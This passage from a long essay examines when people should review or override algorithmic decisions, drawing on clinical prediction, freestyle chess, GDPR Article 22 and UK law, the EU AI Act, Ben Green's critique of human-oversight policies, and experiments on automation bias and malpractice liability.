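| Accept all of them | 45 |
| Accept none | 55 |
| Accept only the broken legs | 63 |
| Accept all except the broken legs | 37 |

The numbers are invented, but Grove and Meehl make the same point. Discouraging clinicians from acting on special facts could make matters worse if they went on weighing the ordinary facts badly. The best policy might be to follow the formula unless there is strong reason to make an exception. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this in 1996, though researchers have since measured overrides by judges and hiring managers. A clinician who never saw the formula's prediction was not overriding it, and might have disagreed with it less often if she had seen it.

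### Chess with computers

The best-known success of a human-computer partnership was in chess, which also suggests that such successes may not last. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new form called Advanced Chess, which let each player consult a computer during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

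ChessBase's *Chess Festival in Benidorm* explains that Advanced Chess generally requires equal hardware, while freestyle chess allows "pretty much anything and everything". In June 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and defeated teams of strong grandmasters. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398. By the standard rating formula, the stronger of them could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Partway through the event, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* still called ZackS a "program" and Stephen its "operator".

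ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two powerful Hydra computers, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, were eliminated in the main section. Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a good way of working with computers could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who worked with one badly. His conclusion is reasonable, but one tournament isn't enough to separate the effect of the amateurs' method from that of their choice of programs or luck.

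According to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006), however, a team "driven by the program Hydra" won the next tournament, in April 2006, and second place went to Vasik Rajlich, an international master assisted by Rybka, a program he had written. Later that year the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to a program running on an ordinary computer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

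People still play with the help of computers in correspondence chess, which allows days for each move. They choose openings and decide which lines their programs should examine longest, rather than finding the moves themselves as they once did. But most games at the highest level are now draws. That could mean the players add nothing to their programs, or that both sides play too well for anyone to gain an advantage. Either way, a person has much less room to improve on the machine than in 2005.

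A doctor using a diagnostic program, like a freestyle chess player, must decide when to trust a machine that is usually right. In other respects, chess is unusually favourable to the machine. The program has the entire position, so the player has no extra information about it. The result is clear within hours or weeks, so developers can test and improve a program over millions of games, and both players agree on what counts as winning. A doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the record, may never learn whether the treatment was right, and may disagree with the patient about what would be a good result. Chess therefore shows that the human contribution can shrink quickly when the person has no private information, but it can't show how quickly this will happen in medicine.

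People may also correct an algorithm less when it is much stronger than they are. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which analysed seven clinical case studies, calls this a "dominance trap". If so, people's contribution may shrink faster than their ability to contribute.

### What the formula should predict

Comparing predictors requires choosing an outcome to measure, which may not be the one the decision is meant to achieve. A university wants to admit people who will do good work over a whole career, but it can only measure their first-year grades. Dawes acknowledged that the outcomes in these studies were short-term and "unprofound", and replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. Critics would need a reason to think formulas lose accuracy faster than people do when predicting further ahead, and in 25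 years they had not produced one.

This answers the objection that the predicted outcome is too short-term, but not the more serious objection that it is the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a formula that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Comparing doctors with the formula on costs would not have revealed the problem either, because a doctor who correctly picked the sicker patients could have scored worse than the formula.

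Defenders of formulas can reply that people have doubtful targets too, and usually don't state them. Grove and Meehl often answer critics by asking whether the clinician would pass the test that the formula failed. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because the formula's target was explicit, and a version that predicted both health and costs removed most of the disparity. Correcting a hundred doctors who each have their own idea of need would be harder. Dawes says that using the less accurate method because it feels more humane is "cheating the people we serve", but that is true only if the method is less accurate about something that matters to them.

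He also argued that a formula doesn't need a measurable target. A university that can't measure career success can still choose facts that probably go with it, such as test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, and weight them equally. His best example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers came down to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

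Choosing equal weights is itself a value judgement, although it mattered less than usual here because all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet. The bigger problem is that a formula has no track record if nobody measures the outcome. The university could apply its rule consistently for years without learning whether it chose better students than the committee would have, and so whether the rule or the committee was the better predictor.

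## The view that a person must decide for reasons other than accuracy

Many lawyers and philosophers would want a person to decide whether to stop someone's welfare payments, even if a system predicted better than caseworkers which claimants were no longer entitled to them. Anyone who thinks the better predictor should decide alone would let the system stop the payments. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, accepted in a 2024 speech that an algorithm can often decide more accurately than a person because it can find patterns that people overlook. But in a later lecture, Sales (2025) called the digital revolution in government a central challenge to the values of good administration.

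This view can mean accepting more mistakes. If the system alone would make 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a caseworker with final authority would make 50, requiring the caseworker leads to 20 more wrong decisions, each of which harms somebody. The reasons for involving her have to be strong enough to justify that harm.

### What a person adds besides accuracy

When the office wrongly stops a woman's payments, it can pay her back regardless of who or what made the mistake. But she may also want somebody to explain the decision and take the blame if the reasons were bad. Blaming a program achieves little because it can't suffer any consequences. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn make this problem worse. Their makers can't fully predict what the machines will do, so it may be unfair to blame the makers, and there may be nobody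 it would be fairer to blame.

Giving a person final authority over each case fills the gap in responsibility only if she has real control, and there are other ways to fill it. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions that officials make without consulting her. A manager could answer in the same way for a system that he chose, tested and can switch off. This would provide the human involvement and control that Raisch and Krakowski think responsibility requires, without a person deciding every case.

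The claimant also needs to be able to contest the decision, which she can't do properly unless she knows that the office used AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found that people often don't know. She also needs the reasons for the decision. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that a fair process can require an authority to give her enough information to understand how it reached the decision. Finally, someone has to hear her case. If she missed an interview because she was in hospital, for example, hearing her may correct a mistake. That is an argument about accuracy, but supporters of this view think the state owes her a hearing even when it is unlikely to change the result.

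A person could do much of this afterwards, on appeal. But the claimant has to manage without the money in the meantime, and has to know how to appeal. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and only 10 of the people affected appeal, at least 40 wrong decisions will stand, however good the appeals process is. The argument for involving a person before the decision takes effect is therefore strongest where a mistake does serious harm quickly.

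Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. A caseworker could lose her job and have to claim the same benefit, but a program never could. An appeals process run by people would not fully meet this concern. The idea is attractive for juries but less convincing for senior officials who will never plausibly need the benefit. Claimants might also reasonably prefer a correct decision to one from somebody who could have been in their place.

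Some decisions have no right answer for a machine to predict. Suppose the law lets the office continue a payment if stopping it would cause undue hardship. Two caseworkers can agree about everything that will happen to a family and still disagree about whether the hardship is undue. The threshold for stopping payments is also a value judgement, like the threshold for recalling a patient, but a legislature can set it once, in public, for everybody. Leaving it to a hundred caseworkers would produce the unwanted variation that Kahneman and his co-authors describe. Values are therefore a good reason for people to choose the rules, but a reason for a person to decide each case only where the law deliberately leaves something to judgement.

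The stakes are higher when a public body makes the decision, because a claimant who dislikes how the welfare office treats her can't go elsewhere. The law usually specifies who may use a public power, and courts can strike down a decision if the wrong person or body made it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers it unclear whether an authority can lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function, according to a Mondaq briefing.

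Automation also concentrates power. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists the "scalability of errors" among the problems that automation creates for administrative law. A fault in an automated system can harm everyone it assesses, rather than only the people whose files one prejudiced caseworker handles. But one system is easier to examine and correct than many caseworkers, as the health-cost formula illustrates.

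Most of these reasons require people to control the process and be available to those it affects, but fewer require a person to make every decision.

### Keeping workers' bargaining power

Economists have a different reason for preferring AI that assists people, which is its effect on workers. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that when machines can substitute for workers, the workers lose economic and political bargaining power and increasingly depend on whoever controls the technology. When machines instead make workers more capable, employers still need them, so workers can insist on a share of what they produce. The trap is that people who have lost their bargaining power have no means of changing the arrangement. Taxing the technology's owners and redistributing the money would help, but the recipients would have little power to keep the payments going.

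Brynjolfsson also thought that augmentation could create more wealth, because it lets people do new things. If someone had automated every task in ancient Greece, the Greeks could have had their pottery and clothing without working, but no modern medicine. But he thought that developers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to automate. The US, for example, taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

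Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson set out the policy side of the argument in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They wanted tools that would help workers such as nurses and electricians take on more expert tasks by giving them better information. Among other measures, they proposed taxing employment at the same rate as investment in equipment and algorithms, and funding research on technology that complements workers.

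Assistance can also weaken a worker's position. A navigation app helps an experienced taxi driver, but it also lets newcomers do the job without learning the streets. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson found that wages tended to rise where automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks and fall where it removed the more expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction, because more people can do a job that needs less expertise.

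The bargaining argument is therefore about which skills employers still need, and it gives little support to giving a person the final decision. A caseworker who only approves a program's recommendations has the last word but is easy to replace. The interests of workers and the public also conflict. If a hospital keeps a less accurate arrangement to protect its radiologists' position, its patients' health suffers. The argument is more useful for deciding which tools to build than for justifying a worse diagnosis.

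### Decisions based solely on automation

European data protection law is the best-known attempt to turn the concerns about accountability and contestability into a rule. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995, and it is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

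Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

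Most disputes are about the word "solely". Suppose a caseworker in the welfare office approves 200 of the system's recommendations a day, each to stop somebody's benefit. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. She is free to reject any of them, but reading a file properly takes her ten minutes, so she could read at most 45 a day.

The caseworker's signature alone does not take the decisions outside Article 22. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The caseworker has the authority, but on most files she doesn't have time to consider the data, so her decisions are probably automated in the legal sense. The office could still make them if national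 law authorised it to, with suitable safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the decisions.

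This left the woman with no way to get an explanation for the refusal. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know. To prevent this, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in National Law Review. The court relied on a finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). It left the German court to check whether national law contained a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). In a separate case in 2025, as Rijo recounts, the court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.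 An organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

If the welfare office buys its recommendations from an outside company and the caseworker approves all 200, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the company has already made the decisions. But the approval rate is not conclusive, as with the radiologist who always followed her program, because whether the caseworker "draws strongly" on the recommendations depends on what she would have done without them. The ruling's application is also less clear when the office runs the system itself, since the court was partly concerned with a gap between two organisations.

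Regulators enforce Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

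The rule in Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, but Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments had agreed their position for negotiations on amending the GDPR.

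### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. The new articles, in the UK GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. They don't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. With Parliament's approval, the government can also make regulations that settle whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement.

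The main change is that an organisation can generally make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive information, such as health data. An automated disability benefit decision that used medical records would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or contract.

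The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has published draft guidance on the test. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
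- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The review must also come before the decision affects anyone, and designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. A manager who reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning has been meaningfully involved.

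The caseworker would fail this test on most of her files. If she spent ten minutes on each of 20 files, she would have 250 minutes left for the other 180, or 83 seconds each. Those 180 probably would not count as human decisions, though the first 20 might. The office could reduce her load to about 45 files a day, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

The second choice might be better for claimants than the present arrangement. If the law accepted the caseworker's signature as human involvement, claimants would lose their specific rights to be told about the automated decision and to obtain human intervention. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, observed that under the earlier UK rules many AI systems were set up to recommend rather than decide, because the restrictions applied only where no person was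 involved. The word "meaningful" is meant to prevent nominal review, but its effect depends on regulators examining how the reviewer works.

In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was also collecting evidence for a statutory code.

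### What the official knew about the system

Even a caseworker who reads every file may know nothing about the system that made the recommendation. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the duty to inquire, a general duty in UK public law, should cover this lack of knowledge. The duty applies to the authority's decision regardless of whether a person was meaningfully involved in making it.

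The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, particularly as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, which the education secretary had not done.

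Huq applies the same reasoning to AI. An authority that relies heavily on a system's recommendation may need to know whether the system is suitable and reliable. Besides the claimant's circumstances, the welfare office might need to find out how often the system is wrong, whether anyone tested it on similar claimants, and what data its developers trained it on. How much it had to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relied on the system.

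Slowing the caseworker down to 45 files a day would not satisfy this duty if neither she nor the office had any idea how reliable the recommendations were. An office with good evidence about the system would have met the duty more fully, even if it still gave her too little time to be meaningfully involved.

Huq's proposed extension of the duty is not settled law, and the existing duty is not very demanding. Authorities largely decide for themselves what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks it is sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system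 becomes to a rational decision. That is plausible, but an authority could try to avoid the duty by understating how much its staff rely on the system, so Huq's approach also needs evidence about how people actually use the recommendations.

### Designing a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems that authorities and companies use for benefits, credit, hiring and policing. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and interrupt the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions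 for areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The system must enable its overseers to stay aware of this bias, particularly when it gives recommendations to people who make the final decision. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, objects that nobody has explained exactly how to do this or who the person should be.

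These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Once these rules apply, the caseworker's 200 approvals a day will not automatically break Article 14, because the article mainly concerns what the system enables her to do. A program with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an easy way to reject a recommendation might comply even if she never rejected one. The office's duty to support her gives her a reason to object to an impossible workload, but the Act sets no minimum time per file. A person who is aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it, and critics of human oversight have evidence that rules like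 these often fail in practice.

The US Defense Department uses a more flexible standard for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike. A commander might decide where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets by itself. The human judgement can come before the individual decisions, whereas the ICO's draft guidance calls for a person to review each one. Approving 200 targets a day would not in itself fail the military standard. Much would depend on how well the commander understood the weapon and the circumstances before authorising its use.

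## The view that human review gives false assurance

Suppose the caseworkers in a welfare office decide 1,000 claims by themselves and get 60 wrong. The office could save money with a system that would get 100 wrong, but the council won't let the system decide alone. The council agrees to use it after the supplier promises that a caseworker will review every recommendation. The caseworker corrects 20 of the system's mistakes but rejects 5 correct recommendations, so the office gets 85 claims wrong, 15 fewer than the system would alone. But the council approved the system only because of the review, and claimants now face 25 more mistakes than before.

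Critics of human oversight can accept that a reviewer catches some mistakes. They object that her presence leads government officials to adopt systems they would otherwise have turned down, often without noticing the tradeoff, and then to blame her when the systems go wrong.

### What oversight policies ask of people

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the most systematic case against these policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. He looked only at review of individual predictions, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, and sorted the documents by what they required.

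| Requirement | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Most high-stakes systems already have a person deciding, and a nominal reviewer may be enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | People are bad at judging which recommendations to override |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | The things that are supposed to make involvement meaningful seldom improve decisions |

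The seven documents in the last row set conditions much like those in the ICO's draft guidance, and Green challenges those conditions with evidence. Judges already have the power to disagree with risk scores, and often use it badly. In several experiments, explanations meant to help people understand a system made them trust its wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. London police officers supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

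Green also gives a more general reason, from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation in the 1980s. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than their original job. The argument is convincing when reviewers have only the information the system had, but weaker when they also have their own. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff did override many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence shows that legislators shouldn't assume review works, but it doesn't show that review never works.

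Green's second charge is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. A score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

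Close cases are the ones in which a wrong score changes the sentence, and a judge who was already undecided is unlikely to notice the error. A court therefore can't resolve the problem by saying that the score should tip only those cases. Green thinks a court that doubted the program's accuracy should have kept it from judges until it improved.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

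One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. They thought the valve was shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They had final authority over the pumps but lacked the information to use it well, and they received much of the blame. A presidential commission traced their errors to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. An inquiry like this can identify causes beyond the mistakes of the people closest to the accident, but few people who lose a benefit or a job get one.

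In a more recent example from Green, Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, as did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, only 4 of every 100 matches are correct, so officers who rejected nine in ten of the wrong matches and kept every correct one would still pursue about 10 wrong people and 4 right ones. The officers were careless, but careful officers could not have made the system safe, and they did not make the decision to use it.

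### Nine jobs for one reviewer

People want a human reviewer for different reasons, which is part of the difficulty. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles. A reviewer may be there to correct mistakes, to keep the system running or shut it down in an emergency, to give reasons, to protect the dignity of those affected, or to bear responsibility. Other roles are to show that someone is looking after human values, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, or to help other people use the system.

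These roles can conflict. If the caseworker will be blamed for a wrong decision, she has a reason to choose whichever answer is easiest to defend, and that is often the system's. If her job is to explain the system's decisions to claimants and calm them down, it is hard for her to tell them that the system was wrong. Slowing the process down may prevent some mistakes, but it also delays payments to people who should have them. A law that requires "human involvement" without choosing between these roles leaves no way to test whether the reviewer has succeeded.

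Crootof and colleagues call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old nickname for comparisons like the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). A policymaker sees that people have compassion and an algorithm doesn't, and so adds a person. But a caseworker with 200 files a day may have no opportunity to be compassionate. Crootof and colleagues propose instead to regulate the person and the machine as one system, with its own ways of failing.

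### Teachers checking marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts will correct an obvious mistake. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's five answers, a list of which ones were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair mark 8, and others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the table shows how far these marks were from the fair one, on average.

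| | Suggested mark too low | Suggested mark too high |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion left unchanged | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Reviewed, with a colleague's label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Reviewed, with an AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too low, the AI label made the remaining error about 22% larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The label made no statistically significant difference when the suggested mark was too high. Teachers therefore corrected an unfairly harsh mark less if they thought an AI had given it. Marks that are too low are worse for the pupil, much as wrongly stopping a benefit is worse for a claimant than wrongly continuing it.

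The size of the remaining errors matters more than who was said to have suggested the mark. Teachers left between 46% and 64% of the original error uncorrected under every label, even though they had the list of correct answers in front of them. Real marking is harder because there is no such list, though a teacher might take more care over a real pupil than over a survey.

The reason for the label's effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the teachers' belief that the harsh AI was competent and accountable. But they asked about this belief only after the teachers had chosen their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

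### The legal risk of disagreeing

A reviewer can correct an AI system only by disagreeing with it, which may put her at legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and signs of disease in a patient's chest in the other.

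In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. For example, when both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third.

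The radiologist was wrong in every version, and a juror could reasonably think that the AI's warning should have made her look again. But a doctor who correctly ignores a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court, so juries mostly see the overrides that went badly. This gives doctors a reason to follow too many warnings. The screening programme that values catching a cancer at 49 times the harm of a needless recall should recall women whose chance of cancer is above 2%. If a radiologist adds another 50 for the legal risk of missing a flagged cancer, her threshold for flagged scans drops to 1/(49 + 50 + 1), or 1%. She will then recall more healthy women, which is the "defensive medicine" that worries Bernstein.

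Another experiment separates the doctor's treatment from the AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy and asked 1,202 US adults to rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose had been.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
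|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42, whichever dose the doctor gave. This drop was modest, and every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. In a sample of 248 German doctors, the reduction was statistically significant only for the non-standard dose.

Hospitals can reduce the risk that jurors will blame a radiologist by having her read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team in which 53% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had done this, compared with 75% when she had read the scan once, though the second reading takes time.

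*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an American Medical Association framework that divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems. Bettelheim reports that the association has since called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. This is unsurprising, since the association represents doctors, but a complete shield would remove one of their reasons to check the AI's output carefully. Sharing liability is easier to defend because it gives developers and health systems a reason to find out how the review works in practice.

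### Testing the review before relying on it

Green would make the agency justify a system before using it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system or careful the reviewer. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would let a trustworthy algorithm largely take over decisions that need little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, he would also have people decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

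The tests would start with members of the public in a laboratory, which is cheap, and then move on to the professionals who would use the system. The welfare office, for instance, could take old claims whose correct outcome it knows, mix in some wrong recommendations, and count how many the caseworker rejects. It would also have to count the correct recommendations she rejects, and give her no more time per file than she has at work. The agency would then publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Since people's behaviour changes with experience, the agency would have to keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

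This is a much better test than asking whether a person signed the decision. But if the evidence is inconclusive, Green would usually leave the decision to people, who haven't had to pass the same test. Grove and Meehl would object that this protects mistakes the office already makes. A fairer rule would require measuring both the system's error rate and the caseworkers' unaided error rate in the same trial.

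In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) looks for oversight in the relationships around the reviewer. Professionals develop much of their expertise by talking to colleagues, and a system that seems certain may discourage them from asking for a second opinion. Banks also wants users and developers to work together on the data and design. A caseworker who notices that the system has penalised a man for missing an interview while he was in hospital can correct his case, but if several caseworkers compare notes and find the same fault, the developer can correct it for everyone. Banks offers a theory rather than a trial, and colleagues can share bad habits as easily as good ones. Still, her approach deals with repeated faults, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time can easily miss.

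### When a weak check is better than none

The obvious reply to these critics is that a reviewer who catches some mistakes is better than no reviewer. The Greek teachers left a lot of the error in place, but the pupils were still much better off than if the suggested marks had stood. Green himself rejects simply removing human oversight.

The reply is right about accuracy when the system will be in use anyway and the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. In the welfare office, 85 mistakes are better than 100. The reply fails if the office would otherwise have kept its caseworkers, who made only 60. It also fails if other people become less careful because she is there. Suppose that, without the review to point to, the supplier would have tested the system again and cut its mistakes from 100 to 75. The system alone would then have made fewer mistakes than the 85 that remain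 with review.

An office can also make a weak check safer by limiting what the reviewer may change. If the caseworker can cancel a decision to stop a payment but can't stop a payment herself, her mistakes will cost the office money but won't leave a family with nothing to live on. Where a system is already running, it makes sense to keep the reviewer while somebody measures what she catches. Until that has been measured, the council should judge a new system as if nobody were going to review its decisions.

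## Does the person know things the model does not?

A caseworker can improve on an AI system only if she knows the right answer in some of the cases it gets wrong and can tell those cases apart from the other cases where they disagree. The success rate she needs depends on the system's accuracy and how much their mistakes overlap.

### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a caseworker and an AI system independently judge whether 100 people are entitled to a benefit, and an inspector then establishes the right answer in every case. Both are right on 70 cases, only the AI on 15, only the caseworker on 10, and neither on 5. The AI scores 85 and the caseworker 80. Later the office buys a system that scores 95 on a similar set of cases, while the caseworker still scores 80.

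| | AI that scores 85 | AI that scores 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 17 |
| Only the caseworker right | 10 | 2 |
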